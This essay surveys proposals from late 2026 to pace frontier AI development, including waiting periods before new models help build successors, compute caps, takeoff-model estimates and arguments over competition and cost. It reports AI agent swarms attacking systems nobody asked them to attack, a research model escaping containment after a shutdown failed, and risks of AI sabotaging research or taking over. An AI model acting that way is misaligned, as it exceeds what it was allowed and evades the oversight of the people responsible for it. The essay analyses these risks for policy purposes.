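In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

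Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers couldn't have used the time well. Models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them to learn about these risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He now believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

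His first step was for companies to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this on its own. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would sometimes need government help, because such agreements can be legally difficult. The third was to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

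*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), from the end of November, outlines a law with five principles, one of which is a speed limit on AI building its own successors. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

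As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for each model that advances the frontier. It is also delaying a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training a model) by six weeks while its other research continues, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026).

### Why a 60-day wait gains four months

Two days after the November essay appeared, Dewi Gould and J Bostock tested the waiting period in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), they found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, and concluded that Amodei's current proposals wouldn't gain the extra year or two he hoped for.

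During the wait, the simulated company keeps working with the best model it is already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. But the delays add up to more than a single wait, because a company using a slightly weaker model finishes its next model a little later, and so starts using that one a little later too.

A simple calculation gives a similar result. Suppose that without a rule, the best model's contribution to research doubles every four months, and that superintelligence is three doublings away, so it arrives in a year. With a wait of length L, the rate of improvement depends on the model the company had at a time L earlier. If g is the growth rate without the rule, the new growth rate g′ satisfies

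g′ = g × e^(−g′L)

With a 60-day wait, g′ is about 77% of g. Each doubling then takes a little over five months instead of four, and superintelligence arrives about three and a half months late. With a 14-day wait, it arrives about four weeks late. The inputs are only illustrative, but these results suggest that the simulation's result doesn't depend on a peculiarity of the AI Futures Project's model.

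By the same calculation, a wait would have to last roughly seven months to gain a full year if companies had to go back to older models as soon as the rule began, and about ten months if they could keep using the ones they had. A wait would also matter proportionally more in a fast takeoff. If the three doublings would otherwise have taken only three months, a 60-day wait would stretch them to about six, doubling the time available for checking even though the company gains about as many days as in the slower case.

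Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's own estimates for two earlier milestones. The figures below, except those in the last column, are medians or single results from simulations.

| Waiting period | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | Delay if all progress stopped during six waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days | 84 days |
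| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait | 360 to 540 days |

About half of the four-month delay seems to come before the first superhuman AI researcher (SAR), so the interval from SAR to superintelligence would be only about two months longer. This estimate is rough because it comes from subtracting one group's median from another group's result.

The last column extends a calculation from *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who found the 14-day offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless, supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control and that no progress happens during each wait. Even then, the company gains less than three months. The simulation more than halves that figure.

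The six-week delay to pretraining gains even less time. In the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days, although the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The gain is small because research continues during the delay, so the delayed run can start with better methods.

Besides adding to the total delay, a waiting period gives evaluators a fixed time to examine each model before it can influence the next one. Fourteen days is enough for a quick outside test. But outside reviews of Anthropic's reports have taken 29 days or more, and one took 67, so even a 60-day wait would sometimes be too short.

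### How the wording of the rule changes the delay

Lifland calls the AI Futures Project's estimates generous to the policy because they assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small model improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". If nobody defines that phrase, a company could improve its model in many small steps, none of them significant, and never have to wait.

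The rule also has to say what the company can't do during the wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post from early November, proposes banning all internal use except safety testing but allowing training to continue. Also stopping training would gain far more time, as the last column of the table shows. But developers could then avoid waits by submitting fewer versions of a model for testing. Better training methods would also go unused during the wait, so progress could jump when training resumed.

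A third choice is when the wait should start. Developers save many versions of a model as they train it, and the one they use may behave differently from the one evaluators tested. annawang proposes that developers file a short digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor, which would start the wait for that version. The wait could begin at 10 days and rise to 90, since some problems, such as those that appear only in swarms or over long projects, take longer to find. An auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for instance if a company needed a newly corrected model to stop one already causing harm.

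Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no model should help build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Millions of users would find failures that a small team of evaluators would miss, and companies couldn't keep their best models secret for long. The total delay would probably be longer than 90 days, because companies normally test a model before releasing it. But a model might be too dangerous to release and still be safe enough to use under close supervision. The company would then have to either release it anyway or not use it to build a successor.

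All these versions are hard to enforce, because a company could let a banned model do research on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore argues that even a rule about delaying internal use needs audited reports of how a company uses its chips. Once auditors can see this, governments could also limit the computing power directly.

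In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. That is roughly three times what a 60-day wait gains. In their illustration, a company that spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research moves most of that share to serving customers and to safety work. They think a year would most likely still be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable policy.

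In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), two of the project's members say that a compute cap slows research immediately, while holding back new models helps more in the long run. That makes sense, because holding models back slows research more as they do more of it. They would combine the two measures if politics allowed it.

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

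OpenAI had already shown that a leading developer can stop some of its work at short notice. In August it described a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face attack (Kahn 2026, in Fortune's AI newsletter). In a second, broader pause, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. An automatic shutdown should have stopped the model but failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

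These pauses weaken the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI halted work on its best models for eleven days during a race, and then did more of its training without live internet access. It also cancelled a model's release in late September. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for Forethought, that such setbacks and failed training runs have delayed the company by weeks to months.

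But both pauses were short, and each followed an incident serious enough that carrying on would have been hard to defend. They don't show that a company would stop for six months because of an argument about what its next model might do. And if OpenAI's researchers kept working with the models they already had, the pauses delayed superintelligence by less than their full length.

The September incident also shows that a waiting period can't contain a model during training. The model got out of a restricted training environment before any wait would have started. A rule about when a finished model may help with research has to come with separate rules for containing models that are still in training.

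Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted pacing to be predictable, verifiable by outsiders and applied to every leading company. He thought companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent incidents and should use the extra time to build them. A company that waits 60 days without testing anything only postpones the risk.

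### Stopping for longer

The AI Futures Project wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement. Lifland explains that the group doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help, so it expects to need many years. The United States' lead over China is far shorter than that, so an American slowdown alone couldn't last long enough. A pause would allow time for negotiations and show China that the United States was serious.

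The group published its proposed agreement, called Plan A, in July. Under the plan, the major powers would agree not to race, and the United States and China would each verify that the other had slowed down. Several companies in several countries would keep working towards superintelligence, slowly and in the open. Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up the trained model, so that outside groups could check their work.

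If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race anyway, the group would have American companies resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. It would also look for ways to slow China down.

In *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026), the group lists simpler rules that the United States could adopt first. It suggests starting with a temporary ban on improving frontier models. A company could comply by spending all its computing power on running models for customers. After that, the government could require at least 70% of computing power to go to customers and 25% to safety research. To stop companies from relabelling capabilities research as safety research, auditors would make them publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Another option is a waiting period of perhaps nine months, about the length needed to gain a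 year under the simple calculation. The wait would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

They would ideally limit risk itself, with independent assessors enforcing the limit. Their example is an existential risk below 1% a month. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11%, so the monthly limit would have to be very strict to keep the yearly risk low. Nobody can yet estimate monthly risk anywhere near that precisely. The group has since argued against using safety cases to set the pace for now, and prefers caps on computing power, which auditors can measure.

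Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree less about timing than "a year or two" and "many years" suggest, partly because Amodei is estimating how much time would greatly reduce the risk, while the group is estimating how much would make it very small. An extra year could halve the risk and still leave it much too high. They mainly disagree about whether the right choices can make the risk very small without a long international slowdown, as Amodei believes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without argument, and that he treats safety as mainly a matter of running a company well. Neither side has a measurement of how fast alignment research is moving, so both figures are judgements.

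Christiano would also stop for longer than Amodei. Mowshowitz reports that in his November interview with Patel, Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Specifically, he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and model weights. A better algorithm is easy to copy and works on chips people already own, so if thieves steal it, a later pause by the company that invented it won't stop anyone else from using it. The security condition is also easier to check than "until alignment is solved", because security experts can try to break in.

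The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July, asked for less. More than 1,100 people at AI companies signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. The letter, which Lifland and colleagues quote, asks the US government to back joint work with other countries on the methods and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. That made it easier to sign and may also have been the right place to start. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means in practice, and expects policymakers to turn to a badly designed version if nobody develops a good one first.

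### Rivals at home and in China

Anthropic waits 14 days and would accept 60 to 90 only if its competitors had to do the same. The usual explanation is that if one company waits and the others don't, the others catch up. Häggström rejects this reasoning on moral grounds. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever anyone else does. He is among those who want companies to stop unilaterally and raise the alarm.

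Häggström's principle is hard to fault if one accepts his premise, but its practical effect depends on how far behind the other companies are. If OpenAI would reach superintelligence two months after Anthropic, a permanent stop by Anthropic would delay superintelligence by about two months, unless it persuaded OpenAI or the government to act. Supporters of a unilateral stop are mostly counting on that persuasion. A legal waiting period would hold back all American companies, but not their Chinese competitors.

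Parrack puts the American lead in AI research at a few months, so a four-month delay that applied only to American companies could use up most of it. But Parrack argues that the lead in computing power matters more. The United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, so it could run about nine times as many AI workers. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a leading Chinese one, which could make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. American companies could therefore give up some of their lead, spend more on safety and still keep pace.

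This reply depends on export controls continuing to limit China's supply of chips. It would also be weaker if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate, since 1.9 is a comparison between single companies. But it answers the claim that any delay means losing. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei makes a similar case and supports three bills in Congress that would restrict China's access to chips.

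Lifland and colleagues add that an American slowdown would slow China too. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and could steal American algorithms or weights, so they would have less to copy if American models improved more slowly. How much this would slow China depends on how much of its progress comes from copying, which outsiders don't know. The effect would also shrink as American companies improved their security, since China could then copy less even without a slowdown.

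### Whom the rules would favour

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in August that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that test and license drivers. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large companies can afford assessments and auditors more easily than start-ups, and a company that helps write the rules may shape them to suit itself. Kahn replied to the August criticism that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

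The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. Mandatory testing by licensed evaluators could make it expensive for a new company to reach the frontier. A waiting period mostly helps companies that are behind, because they can carry on while the leaders are barred from using their best models. Caps on research computing power also restrict the biggest spenders most, but they could protect the leaders by stopping a fast-growing competitor from overtaking them. Their effect on competition would depend on which companies the law covered.

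### What a delay would cost

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If Amodei is right, a four-month delay would lead to many preventable deaths, and a ten-year delay to far more. Delay can be justified only if it lowers the risk of something much worse.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks the price could be permanent. AI advances because chips improve and because investors keep putting in more money, and the investment depends on momentum. A pause would scare investors off, and restarting would be difficult. The post concludes that a pause now probably means a long slump, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate existential risk.

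Investors do get nervous, but that is mainly an argument against a complete halt. Under a waiting period or a cap on research, companies would keep selling access to their models, and a cap might leave them with more chips to serve customers. Leicht similarly considers a full pause a blunder, because development would resume later from a worse position, but he takes seriously the idea of choosing a speed that institutions can handle.

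A moderate delay might slow progress by less than its full length. Parrack compares development to a long race, in which a runner who sets off too fast can finish later than one who keeps a steady pace. OpenAI lost time to emergency pauses and a cancelled release, and had to notify more than 100 organisations about what its agents had done. If 14 days of testing prevented one 11-day shutdown, the net delay would be only three days. This argument works only for short delays, because avoiding accidents could not save the years that the AI Futures Project asks for. The case for a delay that long has to rest on how dangerous superintelligence would be without it.
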